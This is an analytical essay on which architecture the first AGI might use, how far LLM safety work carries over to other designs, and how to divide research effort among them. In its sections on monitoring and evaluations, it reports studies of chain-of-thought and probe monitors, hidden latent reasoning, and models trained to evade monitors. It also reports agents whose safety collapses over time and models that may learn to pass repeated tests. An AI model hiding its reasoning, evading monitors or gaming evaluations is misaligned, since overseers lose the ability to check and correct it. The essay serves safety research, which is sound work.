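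The model has also improved a great deal. With the same Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Some news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixed improvement in the model with improvement in the harness. Tests in which models answer without writing out their reasoning also provide some evidence that the model has improved. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 such tests, whereas GPT-5.5 had done so on four.

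The title of TNW's article is therefore only partly right. The Provider Adapter lets the model use what it has already worked out, but contains no method for solving the games, so it only helps a model that can work things out. This fits Herd's forecast of an LLM at the centre of a system that supplies memory and helps it plan.

Sceptics have more trouble explaining how quickly Astra learns. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won, but Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Still, ARC Prize doesn't call it an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most problems outside a test. The ability to follow a person's intentions may also lag behind problem-solving. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the next version extremely good at hard problems but poor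 at working out what the user wanted.

### Continual learning

An agent that remembers a game until the end has not necessarily learned anything lasting. A major obstacle to lasting learning is the overwriting of old knowledge that Herd describes. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, by the news site Transformer, researchers have known about this "catastrophic forgetting" for over 35 years, and it may even be worse in larger LLMs.

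Developers have several ways to work around the problem. They can mix old training data with the new, or freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights alongside it. An agent can look things up in a database, and some models can take in about 25 novels' worth of text at once. These methods work well for adding facts or making small adjustments, but they don't let an agent get steadily better at a job the way a new employee does.

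Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a full solution would require a system to gather training data from its own experience, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. At present, people prepare the data and decide when the model should learn.

Google has published two designs that change the network itself. Titans, first described in December 2024, adds a small memory module that adjusts its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, uses some weights that change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

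HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's tests showed that HOPE forgot less, but they did not measure whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Liu thought it was "not a breakthrough". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said that his work might be enough but that he doubted it.

Researchers disagree about how long the rest will take. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected it to remain a major bottleneck for years, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI founding member, thought the field was three to five big papers away.

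Others doubt that AI needs a new method. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues that companies only have to keep scaling to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him, since retained reasoning and summaries were enough for Astra to learn unfamiliar games. But each game is short, whereas a person who spends a year in a job learns far more than would fit in a summary, and much of it is hard to put into words.

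A solution to continual learning might be a memory module added to an LLM, or a new training method that never stops, in which case fewer people would call the resulting model an LLM. Either way, many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a model that doesn't change, as Stephanie Chan notes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*

### What LeCun, Sutton and Marcus think is missing

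Three well-known critics think that LLMs lack something more basic than memory, but each has a different ability in mind.

Yann LeCun thinks LLMs lack a good model of the physical world because text describes it in too little detail. A young child learns how objects behave without reading anything. He wants to train systems on video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. They would predict a simplified description of the scene rather than every pixel, because most details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, are unpredictable and unimportant. They would plan by working out how each possible action would change that description.

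Astra's results are evidence against the claim that LLMs can't build world models at all. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and used these to plan its moves. But the games took place on a tidy grid where every action had a definite result, and LeCun's argument is stronger for a robot in an ordinary kitchen.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say but should learn to predict what will happen. In his view, they also have no real goal, so they get no feedback in ordinary use on whether they did the right thing. He wants agents that act, observe the consequences and keep learning from them for as long as they run.

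Developers already use reinforcement learning to train LLMs on problems with checkable answers, which partly addresses this objection. Sutton would still object to starting from human text. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes how general methods beat specialised ones in fields such as chess and Go. Supporters of LLMs often cite it, but Sutton suspects that LLMs will be another method that relied too much on existing human knowledge.

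Gary Marcus thinks large language models lack the explicit symbols used in algebra and ordinary computer programs. He argues that neural networks are unreliable on problems that differ from their training examples, whereas a program that adds two numbers works for any numbers. He therefore expects AGI to combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

The best evidence on this comes from another of ARC Prize's tests, in which Astra could run its own code. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. Marcus can say he recommended exactly this combination. Supporters of LLMs can reply that nobody had to design the symbolic part, because the LLM wrote it when needed. If the first AGI worked like this, both sides could claim they were right about its architecture, so anyone asking Marcus for a forecast should first settle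 which architecture such a system would count as.

### Whether the network is already changing

Developers can change a network's architecture and still train it in much the same way. In a standard transformer, the attention mechanism compares every piece of text with every earlier piece, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation for this step. State-space models and other recurrent designs instead carry forward a summary of fixed size. They need much less computation for long texts, but the summary can lose details.

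Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared these designs in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) by training networks with 8 billion weights on the same data. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but did worse at copying something exactly from earlier text, such as a number from a phone book. A hybrid, with a few attention layers among the state-space layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 percentage points.

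Companies have since released hybrids of their own. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, replace full attention with a more efficient substitute in about three out of four layers. These designs save a lot of computation on long texts, but the gains in ability have been small, far short of the jump that a new paradigm would bring.

Diffusion language models depart further from the usual method of writing one word after another. They begin with masked or scrambled text and fill in many words in parallel. In early comparisons, they needed around 16 times as much computation as standard models to predict text equally well. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion models can outperform standard models when training data is scarce and computation is plentiful, because they keep learning from repeated passes over the same text. That could become important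 if developers run out of new text.

It is difficult to know which architectures the leading companies use now. Google described Gemini 2.5 in 2025 as a transformer in which only part of the network is active at a time. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which describes the model's training but not its architecture. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep an improved design secret, and their leaders may expect one. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman betting that researchers will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor.

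#### The Frankle–Rush wager

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether "a Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle says it will be, and Rush says it won't. This wording of the bet comes from *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market that copies it.

With about a month to go, the published forecasts favour Frankle, but by very different margins. *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a question on the same proposition by will_aldred and elifland on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 72% in October 2024 and 98% a year later, the latter with only 19 forecasters. Traders on Manifold, who bet play money, gave the proposition 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

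The word "transformer-like" probably explains some of the gap, because it is unclear whether a hybrid qualifies, a question one Manifold trader raised. Another trader stopped betting against the transformer because he expected researchers to neglect new networks and work on better reinforcement learning. If he is right, Frankle could win his bet even though the way AI learns has changed completely. A win for Rush might only mean that LLMs had become cheaper to run.

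Another Manifold question, on whether transformer-based systems will be enough for AGI, is more relevant to safety research. It resolves "no" if AGI needs some further breakthrough in architecture or algorithms. People would probably argue about whether a method for continual learning counted as a breakthrough.

### Expert opinion and investment

The survey that sceptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

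These answers are substantial evidence that experts doubted scaling alone would produce AGI, but not that they expected the first AGI to use another architecture. Someone who thought LLMs needed lasting memory could have answered "unlikely" and still expected the first AGI to be an LLM that had it. The respondents also answered before the advances of 2026. Asking them the same question again would show how many had changed their minds.

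Investors have begun to fund alternatives to LLMs, though with much less money. LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which works on world models and announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1 billion. A year earlier, OpenAI had agreed to a single funding round of up to $40 billion. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $2 billion in 2025, but it has disclosed so little about its methods that outsiders can't tell whether it is pursuing an alternative to LLMs.

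A billion dollars is enough to test a new idea at a moderate scale, and perhaps enough to build the cheap kind of AGI that Byrnes expects. It would not be enough to compete with the largest LLMs if the new design needed as much computation as they do.

### Observations that would change the odds

Some results would make it considerably more likely that an LLM comes first:

- METR's staff start using evaluations that an AI designed, or models match people on other tasks that no computer can score.
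- The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside AI companies rises from minutes to a full day, without employees giving them easier work.
- An LLM agent spends months in an unfamiliar job and keeps improving, without retraining by its developer and without losing old skills.

Others would favour a different architecture:

- LLMs continue to improve at mathematics and coding for another two years but hardly improve at work that requires judgement.
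- A system trained mainly on video or its own experience learns practical tasks that LLM-based robots can't, using a similar amount of computation.
- A small model of a new kind beats LLMs of the same size, and its advantage grows as researchers make both larger.

The last of these deserves the most attention from safety researchers, because it could happen while LLMs were still breaking records. It would also be easy to miss. The transformer appeared in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and few people then saw it as a step towards AGI.

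## Which safety results carry over to another architecture

If the first AGI is not a scaled-up version of today's LLMs, some of the safety research on LLMs will still be useful. How much depends on which properties of LLMs the research relies on, and whether the new design shares them. A piece of research can fare in three ways:

- The result carries over, because what researchers learned about the old design is also true of the new one.
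- The method carries over, but researchers have to apply it again and get new results.
- Nothing carries over, because the new design lacks something the method needs.

Transfer is the fraction of safety work on one architecture that remains useful for another. It can be high even if researchers have to redo every result. Suppose a team spends nine months developing a way to use a network's internal activity to detect its false answers, and one month applying it to a particular model. If the method works on a new architecture, the team has to repeat only the last month's work, so 90% of the work carries over.

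### Training on human feedback

Developers use RLHF to make a model helpful and have it refuse dangerous requests, and then rely on the model staying the same. If the weights keep changing after release, this training may wear off, and Stephanie Chan points out that it is too large and expensive to repeat continually. The refusals depend on the same weights that later learning alters, so a model that can forget old skills can also forget its safety training, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

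Alssum, Itani and colleagues measured this on LLaMA2-7B, a fairly small LLM, in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025). They trained it on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals, and then on one new task with harmless data. Afterwards they counted how often it gave a harmful answer to a harmful request.

| How they trained the new task | After maths | After film reviews | After coding |
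|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Replay of old safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

In the replay method, the developer keeps some of the old safety examples and the original model's outputs on them, and penalises the new model for departing from those outputs. For the maths task, 250 stored examples were enough, and the model's maths score fell only from 24.8% to 22%.

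When a tenth of the new data was harmful, replay also cut harmful answers after the maths task from 76.7% to 2.3%. But the model then refused 14.4% of requests that only looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training.

So the method carries over to a model that learns again after its safety training, provided that the developer controls the later training. The experiment included only one later task, but an agent that learned on the job might go through hundreds. If each task erased 0.5% of the remaining safe behaviour, for example, only about 37% would be left after 200 tasks. Replay might repair the damage each time and keep the losses from adding up, but a test with one later task can't show whether it does.

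A developer may also have little control over what the agent learns from. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses this problem. It is part of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, including Seth Herd. The post points out that a company can currently remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, whereas an agent that learns at work would be trained by whatever job it was doing. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about their time, and an agent might change in a similar way. The post suggests that companies could give such an agent a small amount of training in its intended character every day.

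RLHF might be useless for brain-like AGI. If Byrnes is right that feedback mostly selects among behaviours an LLM has already learned from people, a system that didn't imitate people would have no similar behaviours to select from.

### Looking inside a different network

Interpretability researchers need to know how a network is built, and they have mostly studied transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three interpretability methods on Mamba and RWKV networks with up to 7 billion weights. Both are recurrent designs that keep only a fixed-size summary of earlier text.

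Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Researchers record the activity on examples of a behaviour and of its opposite, then add the average difference to the model's activity as it runs. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba, compared with 20 in a transformer of similar size. Steering had little effect on sycophancy in either model.

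Another method, the tuned lens, translates the activity in a middle layer into a prediction of the next word. It also worked on the recurrent networks, and its predictions improved from layer to layer as they do in transformers.

The remaining test is the most relevant to safety. The team trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to recognise correct answers to easy questions in Alice's prompts. They tested the probe on hard questions in Bob's prompts.

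A probe's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen true example above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One simple kind of probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. It did little or no better than guessing on the same two arithmetic tasks in both networks.

These methods carried over because both kinds of network have the features the methods rely on. The tuned lens, for example, needs each layer to add a correction to a running total that passes through the network, as layers do in transformers, Mamba and RWKV. Researchers still had to compute new probes and steering directions for each network, so only the methods carried over, not the results.

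More detailed findings seem less likely to carry over. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activity into features with recognisable meanings. Their transformer had distinct features for different oddities of formatting, while Mamba packed unrelated oddities into what they call "junk drawer" neurons. They attribute this to the limited space in Mamba's summary. However, they compared only one pair of very small networks, and the Mamba network was nearly twice the size of the transformer.

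*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a particular job, in Mamba and a transformer. The circuits scored 0.78 for similarity of activity but only 0.23 for similarity of function. If these scores measure what they are supposed to, parts with similar activity can do different jobs, and a circuit diagram of a transformer would be a poor guide to Mamba.

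Circuit research began with image-recognition networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the versions researchers later developed for transformers don't apply directly to those older networks. The review also lists basic open questions about recurrent networks, including how they store information in their summaries and how to trace cause and effect from one update to the next.

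### Reasoning without words

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought works only if the model reasons in text. Some experimental models use latent reasoning instead. An ordinary LLM chooses a word at each step and adds it to its next input. In latent reasoning, the model passes its internal state, a long list of numbers, directly to the next step.

The main advantage of latent reasoning models so far is that they cost less to run. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports that one such model produced 13 tokens (units of text or hidden steps) per maths problem, while a similar model that wrote out its working produced 30. The first model answered 56% of the problems correctly and the second 59%. A large improvement in ability would give companies a much stronger reason to switch.

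#### Translating hidden steps into text

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the missing intermediate steps by listing the ten words or numbers that best matched each hidden state. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves three crosswords and eight sudokus. The lists for successive steps included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the minutes she spends on crosswords, on sudokus and in total.

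Across four models, they found a complete correct solution for 65–93% of the problems the models got right, but for only 24–36% of those the models got wrong. As a check, they also searched for solutions to unrelated problems and found one only 2–8% of the time.

The researchers also changed a number in a problem to see whether the hidden result changed as expected. In a model based on GPT-2, a small LLM from 2019, they could confirm a full line of reasoning for 67% of correct answers under their strictest test. With the same training method on a model about ten times larger, that share fell by up to 49 percentage points. There was no such drop with a different training method, so it is unclear whether hidden reasoning becomes harder to translate as models grow.

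Both training methods used written solutions as examples, which may be why the hidden steps were so easy to translate. A model that learned to reason in hidden steps from the start might use steps with no equivalent in words. Even a readable step may not affect the answer. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers without hidden reasoning.

Later papers disagree about how much these patterns reveal. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found similar patterns in networks that don't use latent reasoning, and even in untrained ones. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. It reports that changing hidden states in directions identified by probes improved the models' reasoning. This is better evidence than a readable pattern alone, because it shows that the states affect the answer. The largest model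 tested had 8 billion weights.

#### Detecting reliance on a hint

A monitor that can detect misconduct in some other way doesn't need to translate hidden reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave models the same question with and without a hint, such as a user saying what they thought the answer was. They counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to match. Monitors saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on it.

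This table shows how well the monitors did on question sets they hadn't trained on, using the same scale as for the Alice and Bob probes.

| Model's reasoning | What the monitor used | Maths | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Text | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Written | Internal activity | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Hidden, first training method | Internal activity | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Hidden, with extra supervision of each step | Internal activity | 0.85 | 0.53 |

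In maths, monitors lost little when the reasoning was hidden. With common-sense questions, the reasoning was of limited use even when monitors could read it. Ferreira and colleagues explain that when a model relied on a hint in maths, its written working contradicted its answer in 79% of cases, compared with 4% of other cases. With common-sense questions, the model could more easily write something plausible to support the hint.

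They conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internal activity matter more than whether the reasoning is hidden. This is encouraging, but they trained the models to rely on hints, and every model came from the same small LLM. The last row of the table is also a reason for caution, because that monitor scored about 0.78 on familiar questions but close to chance on new ones.

Written reasoning has another advantage that these scores don't fully capture. A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, whereas an LLM can read text and notice a problem it has never trained on. In this experiment, an ordinary LLM with only a written instruction scored 0.87 on the new maths problems. Training a model to avoid detection by either kind of monitor can teach it to hide the evidence.

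The written-reasoning monitor would probably be useless for a brain-like AGI that didn't think in words. Probes might still work if researchers could tell what the system was thinking often enough to label some examples. In a patchwork AGI, a monitor could read the messages between agents if they were in ordinary language.

### Evaluations before release

Tests of how a model behaves depend very little on architecture. Someone can ask a brain-like AGI to help with a cyberattack just as easily as they can ask an LLM. But if the system keeps learning after its release, the results may soon be out of date.

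This can happen even when the weights don't change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied agents that stored lessons from earlier tasks and used them in later ones. In one scenario, an agent's safety stayed stable for dozens of rounds and then suddenly collapsed at round 60. A developer who had tested the agent for 50 rounds would have seen nothing wrong. The paper suggests that particular incidents in an agent's experience can trigger such a change, which makes it hard to predict from a gradual trend.

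Developers could give an agent months of artificial memories before testing it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that these would probably not be realistic enough, because real memories build on one another. An agent might misunderstand an instruction in March, adopt a shortcut because of it in April, and teach the shortcut to other agents in May. A tester who filled the agent's memory with unrelated events would miss problems that develop this way.

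Repeated testing would be more reliable but expensive. In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Models might also learn to pass the tests if the same ones were repeated often enough.

Chan suggests some less demanding checks. A probe or another classifier can run constantly while the model is in use. Testers can also check that certain behavior stays the same when other things change. For instance, a self-driving car may need to learn new traffic laws, but it should obey them equally by day and by night. In February 2026, she said nobody had yet applied these methods to continual learning, and that they probably wouldn't be enough.

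A company could avoid much of the problem by letting an internal model learn, copying it at intervals, and testing each copy before releasing it as a fixed model. The post on continual learning describes this as plausible, especially for agents whose learning could take them far from their original behaviour. Current evaluations would keep most of their value, but customers would get a product that couldn't learn permanently from their work, and a competitor might offer one that could.

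Memory could also make some safety work easier. If an agent stored what it had learned as readable text, a monitor could check that text as well as the agent's actions, and the developer could delete a dangerous lesson without retraining the model. The effect of continual learning on safety therefore depends heavily on whether the agent stores new knowledge in a text file or in the weights.

### Rules based on training computation

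Some regulations apply only to models that took a huge amount of computation to train. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold because of its capabilities. A computation threshold works well if dangerous systems need very large training runs, as the most capable LLMs do.

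A training-compute threshold would work badly for brain-like AGI if Byrnes's low estimate of the computation needed is right. If, for illustration, an LLM in 2022 took 10^24 operations to train, an AGI that needed a thousandth as much would take 10^21, which is 10,000 times below the EU's threshold. If regulators lowered the threshold that far, it would also cover an enormous number of harmless systems.

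Lasting memory causes a different problem, because training would never clearly end. A model might be below the threshold when a company released it and cross it months later by learning from customers. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count that later computation, and whether to add together the computation used by thousands of copies that share what they learn. The basic approach could still work, but lawmakers would have to rewrite the rule.

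A patchwork AGI could form without any single model triggering the rule. For example, 20 agents that each took 10^24 operations to train would have used 2 × 10^25 in total, twice the threshold. Adding up the computation is possible in principle, but a group of agents from different companies may have no obvious boundary and no single owner.

### Theory about idealised agents

A mathematical result, such as the calculation about the off switch, still holds when the architecture changes, but researchers have to check whether the new system is enough like the idealised agent for the result to apply.

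Lasting memory might make an LLM more like the other architecture. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses value systematisation, Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done this. An LLM might start doing it when two of its goals conflict, such as being helpful and being honest, and it has to decide which matters more.

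An LLM without memory would lose its conclusion when the conversation ends, but one with memory could keep it, apply it to other cases and perhaps pass it on to copies of itself. Over time, a loose collection of trained habits could become more like the stable preferences that the theory assumes. The authors expect agents to reflect on their goals in this way, but say that several other researchers disagree. Nobody has measured how often agents do this over months of work.

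Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to fit the theory better than today's LLMs do. A patchwork AGI fits less easily, because a group can have inconsistent preferences even when every member is consistent. Suppose three agents choose between options by majority vote. One ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Like the agent that kept trading fruit, it could pay for a series of swaps and end up with the option it started with.

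### Six kinds of safety work and four designs

In the table, "result" means that existing findings should mostly remain true, "method" means that researchers or regulators would have to redo the work, and "nothing" means that little would be left to reuse. The scaled LLM column includes models with a new network architecture or hidden reasoning. An entry is "measured" if an experiment has tested at least part of the change, even in a small model, and "argued" otherwise.

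| Safety work | Scaled LLM | LLM with lasting memory | Brain-like AGI | Patchwork AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Method (argued) | Method, with replay of safety data (measured) | Nothing (argued) | Method for each agent, not for the group (argued) |
| Interpretability | Method (measured) | Method, repeated as weights change (argued) | Method at best (argued) | Method for each agent (argued) |
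| Reading written reasoning | Method if text remains; probes if it doesn't (measured) | Method, extended to stored memories (argued) | Nothing (argued) | Method, extended to messages (argued) |
| Behavioural evaluations | Method (argued) | Method, repeated during use (measured) | Method, but less informative (argued) | Method, applied to groups (argued) |
| Rules based on training computation | Result (argued) | Method, with a new way of counting (argued) | Nothing (argued) | Method, if regulators can define the group (argued) |
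| Theory about idealised agents | Result, if goals are stable (argued) | Result, if goals become more stable (argued) | Result (argued) | Nothing certain for the group (argued) |

Most entries in the two LLM columns are "method", so work on current models would probably save a lot of effort even if researchers had to repeat the final steps. The entries in the brain-like column vary much more. Theory might carry over almost unchanged, while compute thresholds and monitors that read text could become useless. A single figure for transfer between two architectures would not show these differences, which matter when deciding how much effort to put into each design.

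Only four of the 24 entries rest on measurements, and all four concern LLMs. Mamba handles earlier text differently from a transformer, but developers train both to predict text and adjust their weights in much the same way. The hidden-reasoning models are even more similar to ordinary LLMs, since they started as ordinary LLMs and learned from written solutions. A probe that works on both Mamba and a transformer may therefore depend on something a brain-like AGI wouldn't have, such as concepts learned from human writing.

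Researchers could now apply the same probes to more distantly related systems, such as a game-playing system like AlphaZero, which learned without human examples, or a robot that learns from video. If the probes failed, that would be a reason to lower the estimate for brain-like AGI. If they worked, that would be weaker evidence for raising it, because these systems still use deep learning.

The effects of lasting memory are easier to study, because researchers can already build LLM agents that learn. They could train a probe on an agent's first day, let the agent update its weights through hundreds of different jobs, and see whether the probe still worked. If the probe lost accuracy gradually, they could measure how often it needed retraining. If it failed suddenly, as the agent's safety did at round 60, regular retraining might not be enough.

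## How to divide effort between the likeliest architecture and the others

Suppose a funder has estimated how likely each architecture is to come first and how much safety work would carry over from one to another. The funder still has to decide how much effort to give each one. Giving everything to the likeliest design is simple but leaves nobody preparing for the others.

### How much it would help to know the answer

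Christiano's limit on the cost of not knowing the architecture is a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the likeliest design.

To see why, suppose that safety researchers can do H hours of work before AGI arrives, and that work on one design is useless for any other. If they knew which design AGI would use, all H hours would be useful. If they don't know, they can spend every hour on the most likely design, which has probability p of being the right one, and get pH useful hours on average. Knowing the design would therefore multiply their useful hours by 1/p. A better strategy or overlap between designs could only reduce this factor.

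Knowing the architecture would at most double the average amount of useful work if p = 0.5, and multiply it by at most ten if p = 0.1. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were large-scale decisions about architecture, and that there were relatively few possibilities, which would keep p from being very small.

However, the limit applies only to the average. With p = 0.5, all of the field's work is useful in half of cases, but possibly none of it is in the other half. Guarding against that outcome can multiply the work needed by much more than 1/p. If one design had a 50% chance and five others had 10% each, the limit would be 2, but preparing equally well for all six would take six times as much work as preparing for one.

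*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) recommends that research teams work under different assumptions, because at least some of them are then more likely to be right. Diversifying does have this benefit, but it also lowers the expected number of researchers whose work is relevant. Suppose, for illustration, that LLMs have a 70% chance of coming first, brain-like AGI has 20%, and a single alternative to both has 10%. If 100 researchers all prepare for LLMs, the expected number doing relevant work is 70. If they split 70/20/10, it is 0.7 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 54. Spreading out is worth this loss only if the hundredth researcher on LLMs adds much less than the first few on another architecture.

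### Diminishing returns and the next researcher

Research often has diminishing returns, meaning that each unit of effort on a problem achieves less than the one before. A simple model is that progress grows with the logarithm of effort. Every doubling of effort then adds the same amount of progress, so going from one researcher to two helps as much as going from 50 to 100.

Architectures also differ in how much it matters to prepare for them. An architecture's weight is the probability that it comes first, multiplied by how much advance safety work matters if it does. (These are not neural network weights.) If advance work matters equally for every architecture, the weights are simply the probabilities.

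With logarithmic returns, the aim is to choose the shares of effort x₁, x₂ and x₃ that maximise

w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + w₃ ln x₃

where the w's are the weights. A little more effort on a design is worth w/x, its weight divided by the effort it already gets. If this value is higher for one design than for another, moving someone towards it will help. The best division is the one where all the values are equal, so effort should be proportional to weight. In the illustrative example, the ideal shares are 70%, 20% and 10%.

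Now suppose that the field has divided its effort 95/4/1 instead.

| Design | Weight | Share of effort | Value of a little more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 70 | 95 | 0.74 |
| Brain-like AGI | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Alternative design | 10 | 1 | 10 |

One more researcher is worth about 7 times as much working on brain-like AGI as on LLMs, and about 14 times as much working on the alternative design, although LLMs are by far the most likely to come first. These ratios hold for small additions to a large field. In a field of 100 people, a newcomer would double the work on the alternative design, and returns would diminish noticeably even within that one person's contribution. The ratios would then be about 6 for brain-like AGI and 9.5 for the alternative design.

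Byrnes gives a similar argument for his choice of work in *My AGI safety research*. He writes that nobody knows for sure what kind of algorithm AGI will use, so different people should plan for different kinds, and he thinks the shortage of researchers is much worse for brain-like AGI than for LLMs. He also thinks brain-like AGI is the most likely design, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

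Diminishing returns also weaken Christiano's limit. With probabilities of 70/20/10, the limit is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. But with logarithmic returns, a field that divided its effort ideally would need about 2.2 times as much effort to do as well as one that knew which design would win. The limit is calculated as if every useful hour were worth the same. With logarithmic returns, the early hours on the right design are worth the most, and the field will have spent few hours on that design if it was an unlikely one.

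### The urgency multiplier

The discussion so far has assumed that advance work matters equally for every design. Christiano guessed that it matters perhaps ten times as much if AI comes early (within 15 years, in his essay). He based this on diminishing returns, since many more people would have worked on the problem by the time a later AI arrived.

Applying this multiplier only to LLMs raises their weight from 70 to 700 and leaves the others at 20 and 10. The ideal division becomes about 96/3/1, which is almost exactly how the imaginary field already divides its effort. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the field neglects brain-like AGI, because only one of them thinks LLM work is urgent enough to justify the multiplier.

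But applying the multiplier only to LLMs assumes that no other design can arrive early. In the earlier race between LLMs and a single rival, the rival accounted for about a third of the cases in which AGI arrived within five years. The next table, also illustrative, keeps the overall probabilities at 70/20/10 but lets each design arrive early or late.

| Design | First, and early | First, and late | Weight with tenfold urgency | Ideal share |
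|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 60% | 10% | 610 | 87% |
| Brain-like AGI | 5% | 15% | 65 | 9% |
| Alternative design | 2% | 8% | 28 | 4% |

Most of the effort should still go to LLMs. But at the 95/4/1 division, an extra researcher would again be worth more outside LLM research, about 2.5 times as much on brain-like AGI and over 4 times as much on the alternative.

#### Is ten the right number?

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay about AI careers, uses similar figures. It counts work as three times as valuable if the most important decisions about AI come before 2029, and a third as valuable if they come after 2036, as it would be if they came between those years. That makes work nine times as valuable in the earliest case as in the latest. The numbers come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay says they may be "totally wrong".

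Its reasons come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI arrives later, more people, including world leaders, will have had time to work on the problem. If it arrives soon, researchers can aim their work better, because they probably know which companies will build it and with what techniques. Greenblatt estimated that 15% of what matters would be decided before 2029 and 40% after 2036. With the multipliers, these shares become 44% and 13%.

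The essay applies this to someone considering a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective. Once the multipliers are applied, the degree is no longer worth taking, because the student would miss the most urgent years. A machine learning researcher who needed two years of neuroscience before they could contribute to the safety of brain-like AGI would face much the same choice.

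Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives reasons to use a smaller multiplier for some kinds of work. It reports that the effective altruism community, which includes many people who fund or do AI safety research, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, a field grows tenfold in about 10 to 24 years. If returns to research are logarithmic, an hour of research would then be worth a tenth as much, which fits Christiano's guess fairly well.

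Growth has the opposite effect on work that grows with the field. Someone who trains two researchers today, who then train others, may have produced ten times as much research by the time AI arrives. If each hour of that research is worth a tenth as much, the wait loses nothing. The tenfold multiplier therefore applies better to direct research than to training or fundraising. Forethought similarly concludes that experienced people who can start work on preventing AI takeover now should give more weight to short timelines, while funders should concentrate on scenarios around 2035. Funders may therefore have more reason than researchers to support designs that would take longer to arrive.

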